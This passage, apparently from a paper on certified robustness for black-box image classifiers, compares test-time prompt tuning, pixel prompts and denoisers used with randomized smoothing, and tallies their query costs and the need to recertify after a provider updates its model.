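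Another option is to tune a prompt for each image as it arrives. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) tests several such methods as baselines, with 16 queries per image. These methods need no labels because they look for a prompt that makes the model's prediction more confident. This is risky under attack, since it can also make a wrong prediction more confident. Smoothing would also increase the number of queries, to 1,600 per image if a prompt were tuned for each of 100 noisy copies.

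Fu and Wang propose an API version of smoothing that trains a pixel prompt in this way, although its certificates don't cover changes to the original image. Training the prompt would add little to the total number of queries, since one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 100,000, as many as certifying ten images with 10,000 copies each. Salman and colleagues' surrogate method needs no queries for training.

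A pixel prompt works at the input, as a denoiser does, but it is trained for one provider's model. If the provider updates that model, the customer may have to tune the prompt again. A pixel-trained denoiser needs no retraining, but the customer still has to repeat the certification because the old certificates depend on the old model's votes.
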